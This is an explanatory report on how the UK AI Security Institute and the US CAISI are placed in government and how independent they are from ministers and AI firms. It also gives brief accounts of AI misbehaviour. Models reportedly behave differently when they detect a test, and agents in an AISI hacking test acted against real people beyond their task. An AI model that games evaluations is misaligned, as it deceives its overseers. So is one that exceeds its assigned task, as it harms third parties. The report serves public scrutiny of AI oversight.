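# Where governments place the bodies that review frontier AI models, and how independent those bodies are

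## What a government review body does and what its independence consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest version of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. Since 2023 governments have set up public bodies to examine these models, often before the public can use them. The United Kingdom founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI in this report, although the government renamed it CAISSI in autumn 2026), and the European Commission has its AI Office. The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had formed institutes similar to the British one by May 2026.

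A review body is a public body that tests or assesses frontier models, whether or not it can act on the results. Its findings are its conclusions about a model, as distinct from decisions about what to do with the model. The distinction matters because a government can protect findings from interference while leaving decisions to politicians.

Governments define "frontier" models differently. California's law defines them as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department must recommend each year whether to update that definition, starting by 1 January 2027. The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, instead uses a classified measure of hacking ability,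 and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. An outsider without a security clearance can't check that decision, but can apply California's rule if they know how much computing went into a model.

### From access to finding

To review a model, a government body first needs access to it. Anyone can question a released model as an ordinary customer, but pre-deployment evaluation, meaning testing before public release, requires either the developer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave government testers prototypes of its safeguards and several versions of a model, including some with no protections. Testers can use the unprotected versions to find out what the model can do, and the protected ones to find out how well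 the safeguards limit it.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of work, describes four kinds of test:

- Automated question sets, which another AI model grades after human experts have calibrated it.
- Agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with software tools, for example to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer.
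- Expert red teaming, in which specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help out of the model.
- Human uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people using existing tools such as internet search.

Reviewers start with the tests that take the least effort. At the time of that account, an automated round took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. A worrying result triggered another week or two of manual work, and a serious one could lead to several weeks of expert red teaming, which is a long time for a company with a launch date.

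In April 2026, the AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an example of what a review body produces. It reports that the Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The testers also gave the model a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which they estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, the testers said they could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The evaluation ends with security advice for other organisations.

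These reviews do not pass or fail a model. The UK government's founding paper for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ruled out declaring any system "safe" and gave the institute no responsibility for release decisions. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the AAP release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A reassuring test result is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one, which strengthens the technical case for not declaring systems safe.

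Finally, the review body has to report its findings. AISI's founding paper listed policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public as recipients, but left it to judgement what sharing "appropriately" meant. In practice, developers receive findings early. The New York Times described AISI's red team breaking the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team passes such results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

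### Four tasks, one body or several

Testing is only one of four tasks that governments bundle together in different ways. The others are publishing, deciding and promoting the industry.

A review body can test extensively but publish little. When Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* appeared, AISI had evaluated 22 anonymised models but had published only two detailed evaluations. Withholding some findings is sensible, since a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would also help attackers. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a body is withholding findings for security or for convenience.

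Deciding means blocking a release, ordering a repair or imposing a fine. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them. One argument for not giving the checkers the authority to stop is that, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), institutes can collaborate with companies more easily when other agencies hold the regulatory powers. The same work also records the concern that a comfortable voluntary relationship may make a government less willing to regulate at all.

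Promotion is the easiest of the four to overlook because it rarely appears as a separate job. AISI's founding paper argued that safer systems would "pave the way for increased adoption" of AI in Britain. That aim is respectable, but it gives the reviewer's employer a reason to prefer findings that models are safe. In nuclear safety, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 guide *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* calls for separating regulators from the promoters of nuclear technology, including government agencies.

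### Capture and political direction

Capture and political direction can both influence a review body's findings. A body is captured when it comes to serve the firms it oversees because it depends on them for access, staff, money or information. For example, a testing team might soften its report on a model's ability to answer questions about biological weapons after the developer hints that it may provide the next model too late to test. Political direction occurs when ministers, a president or their offices control what a body studies, concludes or publishes. For example, a minister's office might hold back a critical report until the developer has announced a new data centre in the country.

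*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture by firms need not involve corruption, and that many other special interests could try to sway a central AI regulator. Frontier AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as making capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

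Capture can begin with the choice of a regulator's head. The think tank Policy Exchange, in *Capture of independent sectoral regulators* (2013), gives the example of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States established in 1887 to regulate railroad prices. The railroads secured its chairmanship for a lawyer with strong experience of their industry. Policy Exchange was more worried about "political capture" of British regulators in its own day, which it saw as a key threat.

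Protecting a review body from pressure by either politicians or companies can make it more vulnerable to the other. A body funded by company fees is less exposed to a minister who wants to cut its budget, and *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) treats the source of the budget as part of a regulator's formal independence from politicians. But the body then relies on the companies it examines to pay its staff. Fixing the fee by law reduces this problem because no company can withhold payment, but companies can still lobby over the amount.

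Barring review bodies from hiring AI company staff would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how the models work. The IAEA guide says that independent decisions depend greatly on the competence of a regulator's staff, because a body that cannot judge a company's submission has to trust it. AISI hires from the industry and deals with conflicts of interest as they come up. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, according to The New York Times.

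Distance from ministers can also weaken a reviewer. A reviewer close to a prime minister can use the prime minister's influence when a company is slow to hand over a model, but one moved further away without legal powers can rely only on the company's goodwill.

### Six questions to ask of every body

Gilardi and Maggetti score a regulator's independence on factors such as how long its head serves, how the head can be dismissed, where its budget comes from and whether anyone can overturn its decisions. Six questions adapt that approach to bodies that test AI models. The questions about access and response matter more for these bodies than for an ordinary regulator, because a testing body may have no legal right to either.

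1. Who appoints and dismisses its head? A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons, protects a head who brings bad news. Such protection has to survive the appointment itself, and governments usually keep that in their own hands. The OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries and found that the executive branch appointed most of the heads. Parliaments appointed 15%.

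2. Who pays? In the same survey 88% of regulators received their money one year at a time, which gives whoever approves the budget a yearly opportunity to express displeasure. The IAEA accepts fees from industry but would keep budget approval away from any part of government that promotes the technology.

3. How does it get access? It may have a voluntary access agreement, under which a developer lets a reviewer test a model without being legally obliged to. Or it may have a compulsory information power, a legal power to demand documents, answers or model access, backed by a penalty. Computers matter as well as permission. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independence. In a 2025 joint exercise between national institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks and translated test data, but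 the authors found no record of Kenya running the models itself.

4. Who approves publication? A developer may want trade secrets removed, and a security agency may want the dangerous details removed. Both requests can be reasonable. What matters is who has the last word, and whether readers can see that something is missing.

5. Who must respond to a finding? For most laboratories, Rosenbacke and colleagues write, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Between that and a veto lies a duty on the company or the minister to answer in public by a fixed date. It would not prevent a bad decision, though it would make ignoring the warning harder.

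6. Who can abolish or move it? A body that a minister created by announcement can disappear the same way, while one that rests on a statute normally needs a vote. Outright abolition is the rarer danger. The Institute for Government's *Public bodies reform* cites a British audit of bodies that left the official list between 2016 and 2019: the government had reclassified 143, closed and replaced or merged 35, and closed only seven without a replacement. A reviewer can lose its independence in a reorganisation that leaves its staff at the same desks.

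### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is protection written into law, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal and a right to publish. Actual independence is how far a body in practice reaches and publishes conclusions without outside direction. A reader can assess formal independence quickly from the founding statute, but actual independence takes longer to assess because the evidence is in conduct, such as which staff left for jobs at which companies, how often officials met the firms, and whether an unwelcome report came out on time. Gilardi and Maggetti measure actual independence from politicians and from the regulated industry separately, and report that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

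A body with no legal protection may publish freely for years because its findings have never caused a minister any trouble. That record is little evidence of what will happen when a finding does. No body can be completely independent, either. The IAEA concedes that even a nuclear regulator works within a state's laws and budget and cannot be absolutely independent of the rest of government.

Some people would not want a review body to be independent of ministers. Testers can estimate how much a model would help an inexperienced attacker, but whether a country should accept that danger in return for cheaper software or faster medical research is a question of values, which unelected experts have no special claim to settle. Voters can remove a minister who chooses badly, but not a commissioner halfway through a fixed term.

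The usual reply is that fact-finding should be independent, while decisions should be left to elected politicians. British practice already allows for this. One of the government's three tests for placing a function in a separate public body is whether it must operate independently of ministers to establish facts "with integrity". (The Institute for Government, in *When should public bodies exist* (2023), called the guidance containing these tests poorly calibrated to the modern state.) The reply is a good one, but it does not fully answer the objection, because choosing which dangers to test for and how much capability counts as alarming is also partly a matter of values. Even a body that only reports facts should therefore explain to the public how it chooses them.

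### Where a review body can sit

Placement is a body's position in government. The main possibilities are these.

| Placement | Who stands above the body | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In a government department | A minister or cabinet secretary | AISI, in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (mid-2026); CAISI, in the US Commerce Department |
| In a security agency | The agency's director, who answers to the political leadership | The National Security Agency's role in classified cyber testing under the June 2026 executive order |
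| Inside the European Commission | The commissioners | The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act |
| Outside the departments, as an independent commission | Several members with fixed terms, whom the government can dismiss only for stated reasons | Some nuclear regulators; proposals for AI |

Independence from ministers can be partial. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook* divides Britain's arm's-length bodies into executive agencies, non-departmental public bodies and non-ministerial departments, and tells officials to choose among them by how much freedom from ministerial control the work requires.

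## The UK AI Security Institute under ministers

AISI is a research organisation inside the civil service and fits none of the three types of British arm's-length body. Parliament has never passed a law giving it duties, powers or protection. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI exists to ground government policy in "independent evidence". That can only mean independent of AI companies, because AISI works for the ministers who use its evidence.

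### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023, with Ian Hogarth as chair. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park.

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary in the Labour government, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He explained the change to Parliament ten days later. According to Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, the new name better reflected the staff's priorities, which had always been serious risks such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. Their work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which Kyle's department was addressing elsewhere.

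Kyle created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that he had "instructed the Institute to take a leading role" in testing models from any country, open or closed. AISI has since assessed a Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with CAISI.

Kyle slightly overstated the continuity. When the Sunak government launched the institute, it listed bias and misinformation among the risks that the testers would explore, so the 2025 announcement did narrow the remit, though less than the new name suggests. Kyle warned Parliament that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In June 2026 the institute still listed research on whether AI systems behave as intended, how people could control those that do not, and how AI might influence people's views. The change was modest, but a single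 minister could make it in a conference speech.

### The host department since July 2026

In June 2026 AISI's website listed it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham became prime minister the following month and abolished that department. On 22 July the Cabinet Office announced in *Machinery of government changes* (2026) that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Two days later the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) placed AISI more specifically in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new office that combines No. 10 with the core functions of the Cabinet Office.

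Three cabinet ministers set out the division of the old department in a letter of 8 September, which Parliament lists under the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The letter again assigned AISI to the prime minister's new office (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). As of early December 2026, AISI is in the Cabinet Office, within the office at its centre that also contains No. 10.

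Other documents from that autumn can mislead readers about which department AISI belongs to. Some name the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which took over AI growth, investment and infrastructure but not AISI. Narayan, the AI minister, serves in both departments, so both appear under the minister's name. AISI's own web pages still described it as part of the abolished department at the end of November.

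The move shortened the chain of command. AISI used to answer to a technology secretary, who stood between it and the prime minister, though the prime minister could overrule the secretary. It now shares an office with the prime minister's staff.

### Who runs AISI, pays for it and answers it

Ministers and officials choose AISI's leaders. No statute fixes the director's term or limits the grounds for removal, and the leadership has changed quickly. In June 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. By early September the director was Henry de Zoete, and by late November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell.

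The vice-chair is Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI. Until the end of September 2026, Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leung stepped back from those full-time jobs because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (23 September 2026). Leung then became vice-chair, security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

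The second government post matters most for independence. Burnham created the AI Taskforce in July to use AI to transform public services and increase growth, and it leads efforts to get the public sector to adopt the technology. Narayan leads the taskforce, and its chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. AISI's vice-chair could therefore discuss a model's weaknesses with the testers and, on the same day, advise a unit that wants hospitals to use that model.

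A decent defence of this arrangement is that a growth unit needs someone to tell it when a system is dangerous, and a person who knows AISI's results is well placed to do that. This depends on the testers sharing information with the promoters, but nothing in the announcement prevents the promoters from putting pressure on the testers. The IAEA's advice to keep regulators and promoters apart doesn't bind AISI, which is not a regulator, but the reason behind it applies to anyone whose findings could slow down a programme that colleagues are trying to speed up.

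AISI is publicly funded, so it relies on ministers rather than company fees. As of June 2026 it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but no figure was published for AISI's share. AISI cites "long-term resourcing commitments" on its website, but a later spending review can change them.

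AISI depends on developers voluntarily letting it test their unreleased models. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that two of the most important developers might stop doing so.

AISI publishes research, evaluations and software for testers on its own website, but no law entitles it to publish against a minister's wishes. Some findings reach the public through ministers and developers, who choose what to include. In September, Narayan told Parliament about tests published in May, which showed that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Developers include other findings in their system cards, the reports on testing and risks that they release alongside new models.

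Companies and ministers do not have to respond to the institute's findings, although proposals for a separate AI regulator would give that regulator some power to act on them.

In July 2026, a new prime minister broke up AISI's host department and moved the institute into his own office. No statute prevented this, and a future prime minister could close the institute or merge it into an intelligence agency in the same way.

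### What AISI gains from being close

AISI describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government", with the authority of the state and the expertise of the private sector. That combination helps it recruit. As of June 2026, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A researcher who could earn more at a company may accept a government job that comes with early access to unreleased models and a real chance to influence policy. An independent commission could offer the same access if it had a legal right to it, but would find it harder to offer the same influence.

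AISI's closeness to government also gives it working links with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the national authority on defending computer systems. Kyle cited these links when explaining the institute's new name. In September 2026 Narayan said that AISI would supply evidence as the government considered whether to strengthen its cybersecurity rules for AI systems that act with little supervision. AISI's findings can therefore end up in official guidance even though it has no power to issue rules itself.

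An incident that same summer showed a limit to that link. In August AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people, well outside their assigned task. AISI had connected the agents to the internet to give them the tools a real attacker would have. It then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most testing around the start of October, with support from the NCSC.

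Narayan told Parliament that existing good practice, including the NCSC's advice, combined with thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented that summer's incidents, including similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI therefore had ready access to some of the country's best security advice but still ran a test that the advice would probably have made safe. AISI also investigated its own incident. An outside investigation would have been more convincing, but AISI's place in government did not lead to one.

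The best evidence that the institute's tests find real faults comes from the developers, who have little reason to credit an outsider with finding faults that don't exist. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered, and none that CAISI discovered.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from being close to ministers. CAISI also sits inside a government department, so that placement cannot explain why AISI's discoveries appear in the cards and CAISI's do not. The difference in money and staff is a likelier explanation. Closeness to ministers better explains AISI's influence after a test. Transformer judged that AISI had more influence across its government than CAISI had in Washington, where officials with better access to the president made the main decisions about Anthropic's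 models. Before October, for example, Leung was both in charge of AISI's technology and an adviser to the prime minister.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks from frontier AI. The next day he appeared before the Liaison Committee, whose members chair other Commons committees. One of them, Liam Byrne, asked how the government planned to deal with AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone's ability to keep them safe. Burnham answered by reading from the letter.

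The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), posted that evening, contains two passages by AISI's directors. In the first, they wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this accelerating development. They considered it highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could one day build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they concluded, again stressing their uncertainty, that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported a further line, that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

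No. 10 published the whole letter that afternoon, and its signatories posted it on AISI's website the same day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The testers' uncomfortable technical judgement reached the prime minister, Parliament and the public in about a day. Few independent commissions could hope for that speed, and none could count on a prime minister to read out their conclusions.

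According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and keeping the technology from people who would misuse it.

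The letter is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears. By his office's own account, the prime minister asked AISI to publish it. If Burnham had wanted to keep it private, AISI would have had no legal right to overrule him. A warning from the government's own scientists also supported his plan, announced in September, to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. The passages he read out named no company and criticised no government policy. The episode is good evidence that AISI can speak frankly to a prime minister who wants to hear it, but poor evidence of what happens when its findings are unwelcome, for example if it concluded that a system the government had just bought for the tax office was easy to hijack.

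When a politician explains findings, readers can also mistake the politician's comments for the findings. The Straits Times attributed to AISI the statement that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment, made after the quotation ends. The difference is small, and anyone could check it because the letter was public. If the letter had been private, a reader with only the prime minister's summary could not have told the scientists' judgement from his.

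On the same day, Burnham gave AISI the job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its expertise to companies and other countries. This was a sensible use of skilled staff, but it also meant that a politician was directing what they worked on. If AISI later finds that models meeting those standards are still dangerous, it will have to criticise its own work and the prime minister's main diplomatic project on AI.

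### What ministers could do to it

AISI's placement under ministers carries risks even when they act in good faith. Kyle redirected its work in 2025 for reasons that many people would accept, and Burnham moved it in 2026 to give AI more weight in government. A minister who wanted to weaken AISI could use the same means without changing any of its findings. The minister could tell it to spend next year on fraud instead of on whether models resist human control, or could leave a director's post unfilled.

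Reorganisation is disruptive even when nobody intends harm. Koopman reported that nearly two months after Burnham abolished the technology department, some of its staff still did not know where they would work. Specialists whom AI companies are eager to hire have less reason than most civil servants to stay while they wait to find out.

The people responsible for AISI now have a stronger interest in AI's success than before. As of autumn 2026, Narayan spoke for AISI in Parliament, led the taskforce promoting AI in public services, and held a post in the department responsible for AI investment. These roles could conflict even if he behaved properly. If AISI's results threatened a large investment, the same minister would receive the bad news, be set back by it, and help decide how to respond.

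Parliament might provide a counterweight, but one Commons committee has had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. The committee asked for the meeting in July 2026 because it needed evidence to finish an inquiry into AI, business and the future of work. It waited almost two months for a reply, and AISI then proposed a date during the recess for party conferences, when the MPs would be away. On 7 September the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*: "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." He asked for a response by 15 September.

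Byrne did not suggest in the letter that a minister had blocked the meeting, and there are innocent explanations. In those two months AISI lost its host department and dealt with its own security incident. Still, Narayan's statement about that incident reached Parliament on the day Byrne wrote, so MPs were learning about AISI from its minister while they waited to hear from AISI itself. Sixteen days later Narayan (2026) answered a separate letter from Byrne about AI regulation and agreed to meet him in October, but did not mention AISI in the reply.

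A law could require AISI's director to give evidence when a committee asks, or to send Parliament a report every year. MPs currently depend on the institute and its ministers being willing to provide information. AISI similarly relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

### Whether anyone has suppressed a finding

These official documents and news reports record no case of a minister suppressing or altering an AISI finding. In July 2026, Transformer compared AISI with CAISI and reported that the US administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June, but it reported nothing similar about AISI.

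AISI's incident report of August 2026 is the strongest sign that the institute is independent in practice. AISI admitted that its own test had gone wrong and affected real people, which embarrassed both the institute and a government that had been in office for only a few weeks. The report is better evidence of candour than the November letter because nobody in government gained from it. OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents of their own that summer, which may have made the admission easier.

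The absence of a known case of interference is only mild reassurance, because AISI publishes so few of its evaluations in detail that an outsider would be unlikely to notice a missing one. Ministers could also influence the work without suppressing anything, if staff avoided a test whose result would cause trouble or softened a sentence before a minister saw it. If an official asked AISI to change a conclusion, no statute would require either the official or AISI to disclose the request.

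## The US testing center in the Commerce Department

CAISI is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose stated mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. Transformer reported in July 2026 that some members of Congress thought this mission could conflict with CAISI's job of checking that models are safe.

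Like AISI, CAISI had no statute of its own in mid-2026. A House committee had just advanced a bill to write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI has none of the protections that would make it independent. Its head has no fixed term, and no law gives it a right to publish. The Associated Press has nevertheless called it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department.

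### From safety institute to industry's point of contact

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said its purpose was to reduce the risks of AI models and to mark AI-made content so that people could recognise it. The institute ran a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with it on safety evaluations.

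In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He was acting under President Donald Trump's direction, according to NIST (2025). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* quotes Lutnick's reason: "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But the institute offered guidance and voluntary testing, and had no power to limit anyone.

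The renaming came with a new mission, which mattered more. CAISI became industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries. It also had to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. Its mission statement therefore includes both testing American companies' models and defending those companies against other countries' rules. In Britain, a taskforce separate from AISI promotes AI, although the two share a senior adviser.

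### What it has to spend

Press reports give two different budgets for CAISI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, uses the $10 million a year that Congress provides and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026 by adding half of a $10 million loan that CAISI receives over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, and concluded that AISI had almost six times as much.

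The two ratios are roughly consistent. At about $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million a year is $88 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million. The Associated Press's "one-eighth" implies a British budget nearer $80 million, a small difference that could reflect rounding or the exchange rate. The $15 million figure is better for comparing what the two bodies could spend in 2026, and the $10 million figure for comparing what they can count on, since a two-year loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

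Transformer reported that many observers nonetheless thought CAISI had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

### April and May 2026: a director and a web page

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Burns lasted four days.

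Accounts differ on who ended the appointment. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports the department's account that it selected someone else while Burns was still onboarding. An unnamed official said the department had decided to go in a different direction, which does not explain the decision. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House became involved. Transformer also reported that the White House had stepped in, and that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared it a "supply chain risk".

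The Commerce Department did not argue that Burns, having just left Anthropic, might go easy on its models or appear to, although a government worried about capture could reasonably have done so. The administration also did not seem to have a rule against hiring from AI companies, since Christiano kept his post.

The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works largely for the government. Fall had also run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

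In May the department removed the part of its website that described CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer, which reported the removal, found no explanation for it and did not identify who ordered it. In July, two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that the center was still testing frontier models, so the removal does not necessarily mean that the agreements ended.

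### The June instruction to stop publishing

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several security and economic agencies a part in testing frontier models. A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Cairncross works in the White House and has no post in the Commerce Department.

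The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That worry is reasonable, but it does not explain a pause on all model reports, because a testing body can publish a model's overall score and leave out anything that would help an attacker. People familiar with the matter also told the Journal that some officials believed the order was assigning work CAISI already did to a new group.

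Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal on the record that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. No named official appears to have confirmed it since. Still, the report is probably right in substance. A Republican senator and a Democratic representative each relied on it in a letter to the administration, and Transformer repeated it the following month.

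CAISI could still test models and send the results to other agencies, but those results seem to have had little influence that summer. When the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI had apparently tested the model only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer concluded that the decision came from a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary.

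### A resignation and an acting director

Fall resigned on Monday 20 July, three months after taking the job. A named Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation in Axios' *Scoop*. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason, and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment.

An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April announcement, which introduced Fall as "the next Director" and did not say the post was temporary. Perhaps officials had privately agreed on a short term. They may also have wanted to make the second departure in four months look planned.

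A second named spokesperson said that Arvind Raman would become acting director of the center. Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, had become director of NIST on 30 June. The department said in July that it expected to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that Raman still held both posts.

Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, and the administration can replace an acting director at any time. An acting director can still be competent, and Raman was already Fall's superior.

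### The second change of name

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The next afternoon, NIST edited its general page on the subject, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

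The name change was public from the start and altered very little. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page keeps the main elements of the 2025 version, including voluntary agreements with developers and opposition to burdensome foreign rules. The change does make documents harder to find, because the July joint assessment with AISI carries the old name and the October guidance carries the new one.

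### The White House reporting line

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters summarised the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

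An unnamed White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House made decisions about AI. An unnamed senior Commerce official told the publication that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI.

Four weeks later the Associated Press gave a slightly different account, citing two former government officials who said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials requested anonymity to protect people who still worked there. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI and instead sent a statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

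The two accounts differ. The Information described a planned transfer of three people to two named officials, while the Associated Press described an informal request involving one unnamed office. The three may have stayed at their desks and started taking instructions from elsewhere, or the plan may have changed. As of early November, no named official had confirmed either version.

Even so, the general picture is fairly credible, because sources with different reasons to talk described much the same thing. One account came from someone inside the White House who defended the plan, and the other from former officials worried about the people still working there. A letter from June also slightly supports these accounts. A Republican senator who wanted CAISI to resume publishing addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied in Lutnick, CAISI's official superior.

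If the Commerce official was right about the invitation, the White House was already helping to run CAISI in April, the month Burns lost the job. Cairncross's reported part in the June instruction also makes more sense if he was already helping to manage the office. The October plan would then have extended an arrangement already half a year old.

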